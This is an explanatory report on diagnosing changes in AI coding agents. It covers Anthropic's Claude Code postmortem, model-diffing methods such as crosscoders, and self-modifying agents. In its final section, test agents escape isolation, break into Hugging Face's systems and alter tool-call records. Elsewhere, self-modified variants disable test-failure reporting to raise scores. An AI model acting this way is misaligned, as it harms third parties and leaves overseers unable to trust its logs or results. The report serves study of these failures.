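Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April that the suspected change, a header sent with each request, only hid the reasoning from the screen and saved the time needed to summarise it. He said it did not affect how much the model reasoned, and suggested that the missing text had probably misled Claude when it analysed the transcripts.

That can't explain the decline in February, when no text was missing, and the counts of file reads and edits don't use the reasoning text. Cherny offered two other changes as explanations for February. Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets its own reasoning length, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. The default reasoning effort dropped to medium on 3 March, which was too late to affect February. That leaves adaptive thinking or the new model itself as possible explanations.

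Cherny attributed the complaint mainly to the default effort level and closed it. In the replies, several users objected that they were already using high effort, and another wrote that the report's author had all the suggested settings at their maximum. Others doubted a report that Claude had written about its own logs.

One of the users on high effort sent five transcripts, which Cherny checked against Anthropic's server records. He confirmed that every request was set to high effort. In the turns where the agent had invented facts, such as part of a commit's identifier, the model had produced no reasoning, whereas the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. The user did, and reported similarly poor results.

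Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user are a small sample, and the turns without reasoning may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, Cherny's check ruled out the default effort setting as the cause in those sessions, which the user's local logs apparently could not do.

### The postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes:

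| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Claude Code notified users of the change, but most kept the new default.

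The bug came from a change meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the deletions also prevented the servers from reusing earlier calculations, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

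Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on the server and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

As part of the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had, so this is only weak evidence of a difference in ability.

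#### The 3 per cent drop

The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines of the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

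Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or a margin of error for the 3 per cent drop. Detecting a fall from 50 to 47 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 4,300 independent attempts per version. A broader set of evaluations is also more likely to show a drop by chance, although this drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic adds that the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3 per cent figure may not apply to the same instruction in a different prompt.

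According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user found the instruction still in the prompt after Anthropic said it was gone. He wrote a script to counter five kinds of failure and got better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed all five problems at once, so the improvement can't show which one mattered.

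### Comparing the two accounts

InfoQ also writes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report align closely with the three causes in the postmortem. The dates fit less well. The logs end on 1 April, so they contain nothing from the period of the third change and only a week from the period of the bug. The weekly figures also show that much of the decline came before any of the three:

| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Known changes that week |
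|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered, hiding of reasoning begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

#### The hidden text

The analysis was probably wrong to connect the decline with the header, since the decline began weeks earlier. Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that the header changed just the display, but users could have tested it. For several days in early March, some blocks were hidden and others visible (about a quarter were hidden on 7 March), so Vanik could have compared sessions with and without visible reasoning from the same day. Users could also have used a setting to turn the summaries back on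 for a randomly chosen half of their sessions, then compared the results.

#### The decline in February

The outside logs are most useful here because they show a large change in behaviour on one user's machine by mid-February. Anthropic's postmortem says the company began investigating complaints in early March. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking or explain the February decline, and Cherny's reply is the only statement from Anthropic that does.

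Adaptive thinking fits the dates, but it became the default when a new model launched, so the logs can't separate their effects. An experiment could have done so by running the same tasks on the older model, on Opus 4.6 with a fixed amount of reasoning, and on Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the model, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adaptive thinking. Some users turned adaptive thinking off and reported opposite results, but none published a controlled comparison. The user whose results stayed poor probably turned it off before 10 April, while the deletion bug was still active.

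#### The decline in March

Between the weeks of 23 February and 30 March, the number of reads per edit halved again, from 3.2 to 1.6. The lower default effort may not explain this drop, because the estimated length of reasoning rose slightly, from 560 characters at the start of March to 600 after the 12th. If Vanik had already set the effort himself, the new default wouldn't have affected him. Anthropic's servers record the effort requested each time, so those records would show whether it fell in his sessions.

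The same numbers are a problem for the analysis's own theory that shorter reasoning made the agent careless. In March the agent read less and less, yet its reasoning stayed about the same length. One possible explanation is that the median length covers only turns in which the model reasoned, so it wouldn't reflect an increase in turns without reasoning. Hidden blocks still have signatures, so Vanik could probably have counted the turns without a signature.

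The bug's effects may appear in the last week of the logs. Between 24 March and 1 April, users' interruptions rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, and self-corrections from 21.0 to 26.6. The log entries are timestamped, so Vanik could have found sessions with a gap of more than an hour and checked whether the agent got worse after the gap. Nobody outside Anthropic knew to check this in early April, but anyone who kept their logs could have done so after the postmortem.

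The three changes don't explain every complaint. The user who sent in the transcripts had always used high effort and first noticed problems around 20 March, six days before the bug. His early problems may have come from adaptive thinking, chance, or something that neither account mentions. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected. The postmortem doesn't address those complaints.

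#### The servers

Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that its API, through which other programs use Claude, and the software that runs the models were unaffected, but outsiders also have only its word for this. They had some reason to wonder. Clubic reports that daily users rose from 4 million in January to 11.3 million in early March, and that there were major outages on several days in late March and early April. In 2025, the company had also overlooked faults in the software that runs the models for weeks.

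A customer could have checked this claim if they had run the same tasks through the API every week since January with their own unchanged harness. Steady results would have supported Anthropic and pointed to Claude Code's software and settings. The session files couldn't replace such a test, because Vanik's tasks, the model and Claude Code had all changed over those months.

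## Comparing the model's internals before and after an update

A replay can show that the new weights solve more faults than the old ones. Anyone with both sets of weights, usually the provider, can also compare the two models' internals to see what training changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the programs that list differences between two versions of a file. It may help explain a gain and judge whether the old model already had most of what the gain required.

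### Weight differences

If the file digests don't match, the next step is to compare the numbers themselves. When both versions have the same architecture (the same layers, with the same sizes), every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the investigator can subtract:

ΔW = W_new - W_old

Adding up the squared differences within each layer shows where training changed the model. If the provider trained only the last ten layers, for example, the sums for all earlier layers will be zero.

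The size of the differences between the two models' internals doesn't measure the change in ability. A tiny model with two weights might multiply its input by 2 and then by 6, while a second multiplies it by 4 and then by 3. Both weights differ, yet both models return 12 times the input. A very small difference can also have a large effect on behavior. If the old model gives "ask for permission" a score of 5.01 and "edit the file" a score of 5.00, raising the second score by 0.02 is enough to make it edit the file, which it could already do.

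Large differences may also be rare after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models stayed very close to their originals.

### Activation differences

As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. An investigator can give both models the same text, record the activations at the same layer and token, and subtract:

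δ = h_new - h_old

The difference between the model's internals before and after an update, measured at a single token, reflects both the training and the details of that text. Averaging the difference over many texts leaves what the update added to all of them. Minder and colleagues averaged over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, using the middle layer and the first five tokens of each sample.

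They interpreted the average difference in two main ways. First, they inserted it into a model processing a simple repetition prompt and noted which tokens the model predicted. Second, they steered the new model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

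The test covered 33 models that the team or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or hiding a particular word. An AI agent had to work out each model's purpose. With these results and five questions to each pair of models, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results did so for 39 per cent.

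To test what the difference did, the researchers replaced the new model's activation with the old model's only along that direction. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The difference was therefore largely a constant bias towards the training subject, which is a form of overfitting rather than a skill.

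The method would probably find little in the provider's June release. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during fine-tuning, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for naming only the broad subject. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

### Crosscoders

An average difference gives one direction, but an update may change thousands of things, each of which matters only for certain inputs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a separate, simpler network that breaks the activations of both models into features. Features are recurring patterns that ideally each stand for one concept, such as a failed test.

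The crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E_old h_old + E_new h_new + b)

E_old, E_new and b are numbers that the crosscoder learns, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature i also has two directions, d_i,old and d_i,new, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild each model's activation:

- rebuilt h_old = sum over i of f_i × d_i,old + c_old
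- rebuilt h_new = sum over i of f_i × d_i,new + c_new

Training looks for the numbers that minimise this objective:

loss = |h_old - rebuilt h_old|² + |h_new - rebuilt h_new|² + λ × sum over i of f_i (|d_i,old| + |d_i,new|)

The vertical bars mean length. The first two terms penalise poor reconstructions, and the last penalises every active feature, so the crosscoder uses only a few for each token. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features.

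The lengths of the two directions then sort the features:

r_i = |d_i,new| / (|d_i,old| + |d_i,new|)

A value near 1 suggests that only the new model uses the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the old model does, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to produce it. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. For a few thousand shared features, the two models' directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts differently, so an investigator who looks only at new features could miss an important change. They described all their results as preliminary.

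#### Why shared features can look new

In an earlier paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways this objective can make a shared feature look new.

One is that the penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and λ is 1. An accurate reconstruction needs a direction of length 1.5 in the new model and 0.4 in the old one. For the new model, the crosscoder minimises (1.5 - d)² + d, which gives d = 1. For the old model, it minimises (0.4 - d)² + d, which gives d = 0, because any increase in d adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. The feature then has r = 1 and looks entirely new, although the old model used it at about a quarter of the strength.

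The crosscoder may also represent one concept with two features, one for each model. The researchers found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their check, called latent scaling, asks how well the new model's direction explains the old model's activations. It finds the multiple β_old of f_i × d_i,new that best fits h_old across many texts, then the multiple β_new that best fits h_new, and divides:

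ν = β_old / β_new

A truly new feature should have a ratio near 0, and one equally present in both models should have a ratio near 1. In the example above, ν is 0.4 / 1.5, or about 0.27, so the check detects the old model's weak version of the feature.

They also recommend a different training method, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across each batch of texts. They tried both methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original method labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check, while most of the features that BatchTopK labelled as chat-specific passed.

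Even a corrected crosscoder can't show whether the model learned a feature during the update or already had it and now activates it on different inputs. An investigator needs to know this to determine whether an ability is new.

#### Making room for differences

Two versions of a model share most of their features, so a crosscoder gains more by describing what they share than what differs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features found in only one model also tend to combine several unrelated meanings. They think this is because features compete for limited space. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, so a feature used by only one has to capture more to be worth including.

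Researchers have tried two remedies. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the objective that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference between the two activations, using only the features reserved for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the features in advance into a group for each model and a shared group. In a simulation with known answers, the second method found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

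### Comparisons of released models

Jiralerspong, an Anthropic fellow, and Bricken, of Anthropic, used their crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they left the feature alone, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It gave a more truthful answer when they turned the feature down and something like propaganda when they turned it up.

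Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted text. When they turned the feature down, the model tried to reproduce the text but became much less coherent and usually invented the words. The feature therefore controls whether the model tries, and turning it down gave no evidence that the model could recite the text accurately.

Most features in the model-specific groups did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the crosscoder found the Communist Party feature every time but an American exceptionalism feature in Llama only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) presents it as a way to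 look for behaviour that standard release tests might miss.

Researchers suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before release, though nobody has tested this. They also report that Anthropic used model diffing to track when Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise evaluations during its training.

Reading the models' answers may work as well as comparing their internals when the change is visible in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the stable and preview versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One method used a language model to describe the differences, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, which extracts features much as a crosscoder does. Both methods showed that the preview used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The two methods were about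 equally accurate. Neither result indicates that the preview had become more capable.

### Whether fine-tuning creates mechanisms or reuses them

Early studies mostly found that fine-tuning reused abilities the model already had. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found, in controlled tasks, that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem to have changed. The model began using the ability again after a few further training steps on a task that needed it. These results, like those from the password-locked models, show that an ability can be missing from a model's behaviour while most of the machinery for it remains.

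Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. They copied activations from one model into another during the task to see which parts did the same job in both. The fine-tuned models still used the base model's circuit, the set of components that performs the task, and had strengthened it with some additional components. The study covered only one task and three fine-tuned models, and the researchers say more cases are needed to show that the pattern is typical.

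Training methods may differ in how much they reuse a model's existing features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning based on whether its final answers were correct. They repeated this with a second base model and compared the versions with crosscoders. Most features were shared in every case, but imitation produced many more features specific to the trained model than reinforcement learning did, which produced few.

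This fits the view in the pass@k dispute that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. But it doesn't prove that view, because a model could gain an ability by connecting old features in a new way, and a list of features from one layer might not show the new connection.

### From a new feature to a new ability

A feature that appears along with a new ability may be a by-product of training. To find out whether it contributes, an investigator can remove it from the new model (ablation) and add it to the old one (transplant):

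- ablation: h_new - f_i × d_i,new
- transplant: h_old + f_i × d_i,new

The rest of each model then runs as usual, and the investigator measures success on the actual tasks.

In the June case, replacing only the model's weights raised the full system's success rate from 41 to 46 per cent. Suppose removing a feature from the new model lowers its rate to 43 per cent, and adding that feature to the old model raises the old model's rate to 44 per cent. This would be good evidence that the feature accounts for about 3 of the 5 points, and that the old model already had the other parts needed to use it. If removing the feature lowers the new model's rate but adding it to the old model has no effect, the old model may lack those other parts. The removal may also have damaged the new model more generally, in which case it should also do worse on unrelated tasks.

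As with the earlier noisy tests, detecting such small effects takes thousands of attempts per version.

If the investigator calculates the transplanted strength, f_i, by running the new model on the same fault, the transplant could pass on part of the answer, because the new model may already have located the faulty line. Using a fixed strength avoids this.

#### Fifty features in a reasoning model

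Shi and colleagues carried out both interventions. They took five general benchmarks and collected the questions that the base model answered incorrectly and the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly. They then kept the features that were more active in the trained model on these questions and that passed their threshold on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for the smaller model, Qwen3 4B, and 16 for the larger, Qwen2.5 7B.

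Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions. Fixing the same features at a high value made the base models answer 12.5 to 56 per cent correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it.

The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. They were all ones that the base models got wrong and the trained models got right, so the base models started at 0 per cent and the trained ones at 100. Any disturbance could only raise the first score and lower the second. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. The smaller base model gained between 21 and 38 points, which is roughly what such guessing would produce. It is somewhat reassuring that the interventions had similar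 effects on two other benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. A stronger test would change the same number of randomly chosen features by the same amount, and would use new questions, including some that the base model got right.

#### One feature for calling tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. Turning up a single feature in the trained version raised its rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points (95 per cent interval 48 to 82).

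This result may not show that the feature turns on an ability, because a call counted as correct if it named any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not the tool suited the task. In one example, the model originally replied that the request was unclear and asked for details. With the feature turned up, it invented a request to split a list of numbers and called a tool to do it. Shportko and colleagues say that they measured a propensity and didn't look for the prompt that would best bring out tool use in the base model. The 65 points are also the best result from many settings, measured on 40 prompts and not repeated on new ones. The researchers didn't remove the feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model depends on it.

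The crosscoder itself also changed the results. When the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and changed nothing else, correct calls rose from 19 to 50 per cent on average across 48 crosscoders. They suggest that the reconstruction filters out noise. The same replacement raised the base model's rate from 0 to 6.8 per cent, though it never produced a call in the required format. An investigator should therefore also run each model with its activations reconstructed but no feature altered, to separate the effect of altering the feature from the effect of the crosscoder.

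A feature may also raise scores by making the model work longer. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), steering certain features made a reasoning model either finish its answer or keep reasoning. If a transplant makes the old agent reason for twice as long, the fair comparison is with the unmodified old agent at a higher effort setting.

### Where the comparison fails

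Training can spread a change over many features, each with an effect too small to measure. Removing features one at a time can miss such a change, because the remaining features may compensate. Removing them in groups helps, but identifies the responsible features less precisely. How concentrated a change appears also depends on the crosscoder. Shportko and colleagues needed one feature to reach their best result with a divided crosscoder, but 33 to reach a similar result with a standard one.

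The crosscoder's list of features is also incomplete. Minder and colleagues added every feature's contribution from the chat version of Gemma to the base version's activations, then ran the result through the chat version's remaining layers. This closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two versions' predictions over whole responses, and 78 per cent over roughly the first nine tokens. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. An investigator who finds no feature for fault repair therefore can't conclude that the weights contain nothing new.

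If the provider built the June model with a new architecture, there are no matching weights to subtract, and the activations may differ in length. A crosscoder can still compare the two models, but the investigator must first align their tokens, because the models divide text differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a feature found in only one model is a representation specific to that model, and that the other model may represent the same concept in another form. A feature found in only one of two unrelated models is therefore weak evidence that only that model has the related ability.

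None of these methods can detect a gain that comes from outside the weights. If the investigator runs the same text through identical weights, every difference is zero apart from rounding, even if one agent had a test runner and the other didn't. The investigator also has to use the same text for both models, because activations saved from real runs in May and June would show many differences that come only from the new prompt. In the June case, comparing the two models' internals could help explain only the part of the gain that came from the new weights.

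## Systems that alter themselves

An agent can also improve without anyone changing it. Suppose the company's records for July show no change by the provider, the engineer or the administrator, yet the agent now repairs a kind of fault that it couldn't repair in June. Its weights are the same, but it has been writing files, and some of them affect what it does next.

### How a system gains ability with fixed weights

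In the simplest case, the agent writes itself a note. After a failed repair, for example, it records in its memory that renaming a field in the billing code also breaks the export code, and the harness gives it that note in later sessions. A skill file contains longer instructions for one kind of task, and the harness loads the file when such a task arrives. The agent may also write itself a tool, such as a script that lists every file that uses a given function. If it has permission to edit its own harness, it can change how it reads files or how often it retries. It can also start other agents and divide the work among them.

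The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a software fault, and Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while the program is running. Comparing copies of the disk from before and after such a replacement might reveal nothing, because the change can be made in the computer's working memory without being saved to disk.

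*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA, an agent that edits its own code, improved from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates what a self-improving system can rewrite, such as its code, from the resources it relies on, such as calls to a model. If only the rewritable part changed, investigators should attribute any gain to the whole system rather than to the model's weights, but they still have to check that the calls went to the same model throughout.

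### Rebuilding the changes from traces

To recover each edit, the investigator first applies every edit recorded in the tool calls to the last complete copy of the agent's files, then compares the result with the files on disk. If a rebuilt note has 40 lines and the one on disk has 43, the extra three came from something other than a recorded edit. A person may have added them, or the agent may have run a program that wrote them, in which case the transcript may contain only the command.

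Next, the investigator links each run to the run that started it, using the earlier run's transcript if there is one. If it is missing, an unusual phrase or an identical file in both runs can suggest a link, although both runs may have copied it from somewhere else.

The last step is to mark which later successes used which earlier product. An invented record from July might look like this:

| Run | Started by | What the trace shows | Repair |
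|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Fault report | Writes the note about billing and export code | Fails |
| 15 | Run 14 | Writes the script that lists affected files | None attempted |
| 22 | Fault report | Loads the note | Succeeds |
| 27 | Fault report | Loads the note and runs the script | Succeeds |
| 31 | Fault report | Uses neither | Succeeds |

The script existed before run 22, but the agent didn't use it there, so the script can't explain that repair. The agent sometimes succeeds without the note or the script, as it did in run 31. Even in run 27, the trace shows only that the agent had the note and the script's output, and the agent might have made the repair without them.

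#### Deleting the product and running again

To test whether the note helps the July agent repair faults, the investigator makes two copies of the agent, deletes the note from one, and gives both the same faults to repair. Suppose that out of 60 faults, both copies repair 18, only the copy with the note repairs 15, only the copy without it repairs 3, and neither repairs 24. The note then raises the success rate from 35 to 55 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase, using the formula for paired comparisons, is 20 percentage points plus or minus 13.

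Both copies should start each fault in a new session and be unable to save new notes. Otherwise, the copy without the note may write it again. The faults should also be ones the agent hadn't seen when it wrote the note. If the note contains the solution to fault 212, repairing that fault shows only that the agent can look up an answer.

Deletion shows what the agent depends on now, which may differ from what it needed to reach its current state. Suppose the agent wrote the script only because it had learned of the problem from the note. By the end of July it relies on the script alone, so deleting the note changes nothing. To find out whether the note mattered, the investigator would have to restore the agent as it was before it wrote the script, delete the note and let it continue, preferably several times.

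The investigator can also give the note to the May agent. If its success rate rises by the same amount, the note is probably enough to explain the gain.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some research systems record their own changes far more thoroughly than a company is likely to. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build one before capable language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help.

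One self-modifying system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects one agent, which edits its own source code to produce a new variant. The system then scores the variant on programming tasks. Because it keeps earlier variants, it can return to one and try a different edit, so the archive branches like a family tree. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, scores rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

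With such a tree, an investigator can answer several of the questions that were difficult in the June case. Every variant has a known parent, so the investigator can trace the best variant back to the original agent and list the edits in order, with the scores before and after each one. One edit may still contain several changes, which need separate tests.

#### Luck in choosing the best variant

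The best score in a large archive is partly luck. Suppose a system produces 80 variants, all with the same true success rate of 30 per cent, and tests each on 60 tasks. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest will typically be around 44 per cent. Luck couldn't plausibly raise a score from 20 per cent to 50 on a test of that size, but it could account for part of the rise. Testing the chosen variant on new tasks removes this bias.

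#### Two controls

A gain over many rounds doesn't show that self-modification caused it. In one control, the original agent makes all the edits, so the variants may get better at repairing code but never use that skill to edit themselves. If this control does as well as the full system, self-modification contributed little. In another control, the system keeps only its latest version. If this control does much worse than the full system, returning to earlier variants was important.

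#### Variants that defeat the measure

The family tree can also expose a variant that raised its score without getting better at the tasks. Suppose a score jumps from 34 to 70 per cent in one step, and the edit at that step stops the harness from reporting failed tests. Undoing the edit should bring the score back to about 34. The tree also shows which later variants inherited the edit, and whose scores are therefore also suspect. These checks work only if the variants couldn't alter the archive.

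### Successors in 2026

Later systems have higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 78.3 per cent on the same set for a system by Liu and colleagues. With only 60 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The systems also used different models, so the scores don't show how much the methods of self-modification have improved.

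The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on a variant's clade, which is the variant and all its descendants. An edit may not improve a variant's own score but still lead to better descendants. An investigator who looked only for jumps in score between parent and child would miss such an edit.

In most earlier systems, an agent edits its code after looking at one run, usually a recent failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases its edits on comparisons instead, and stores each variant's source code with its results. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. To explain one of its edits, an investigator would need both the agent's code and the version of that procedure in use at the time.

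AIDE², also from 2026, keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. This makes the test harder to exploit, but rewrites can still pass by luck if the system reuses the same hidden tasks for hundreds of them.

### The Hugging Face incident as a log investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many of the agents used a shared internal service as a message board, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The message board served as a shared memory, so the investigators faced the same problem as with the agent's notes, on a much larger scale.

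#### The records

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected their cases on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

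OpenAI had its own server records and the reasoning from millions of training and evaluation runs. It also let three outsiders work on its premises for six days. Two were METR employees, and the third, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's servers themselves. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

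#### How the sample improved

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what the transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

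OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a probable author. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that these recorded only a little over 90 per cent of the activity because many had gaps. The first set had contained a lot of relevant material, and without the random check nobody could have known how much was missing.

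#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. One estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without any.

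#### The sequence

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service, which they already use for messages |
| 4 to 6 July | Their activity causes an outage, and OpenAI switches to a fresh copy without the old messages |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board, and within three hours 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
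| 9 July | The agent hands its notes to a newer one with the same task, which begins to organise the others |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and most of those on the board join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

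In total, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

#### What the investigators could not rule out

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had altered the record to make a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. All the cases it found were small experiments, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to detect. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Until someone reconciles them, the recorded result of a tool call in these transcripts is weaker evidence than usual.

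The investigators also couldn't read most of the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. METR says it can't rule out deliberate deception by the model, although it noticed none.

### A stronger model, weaker safeguards or shared findings

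The outcome could have come from a more capable model, from the missing safeguards, or from hundreds of agents passing on what they had found. The records contain some evidence on each of these causes, but not enough to separate them well.

#### The model

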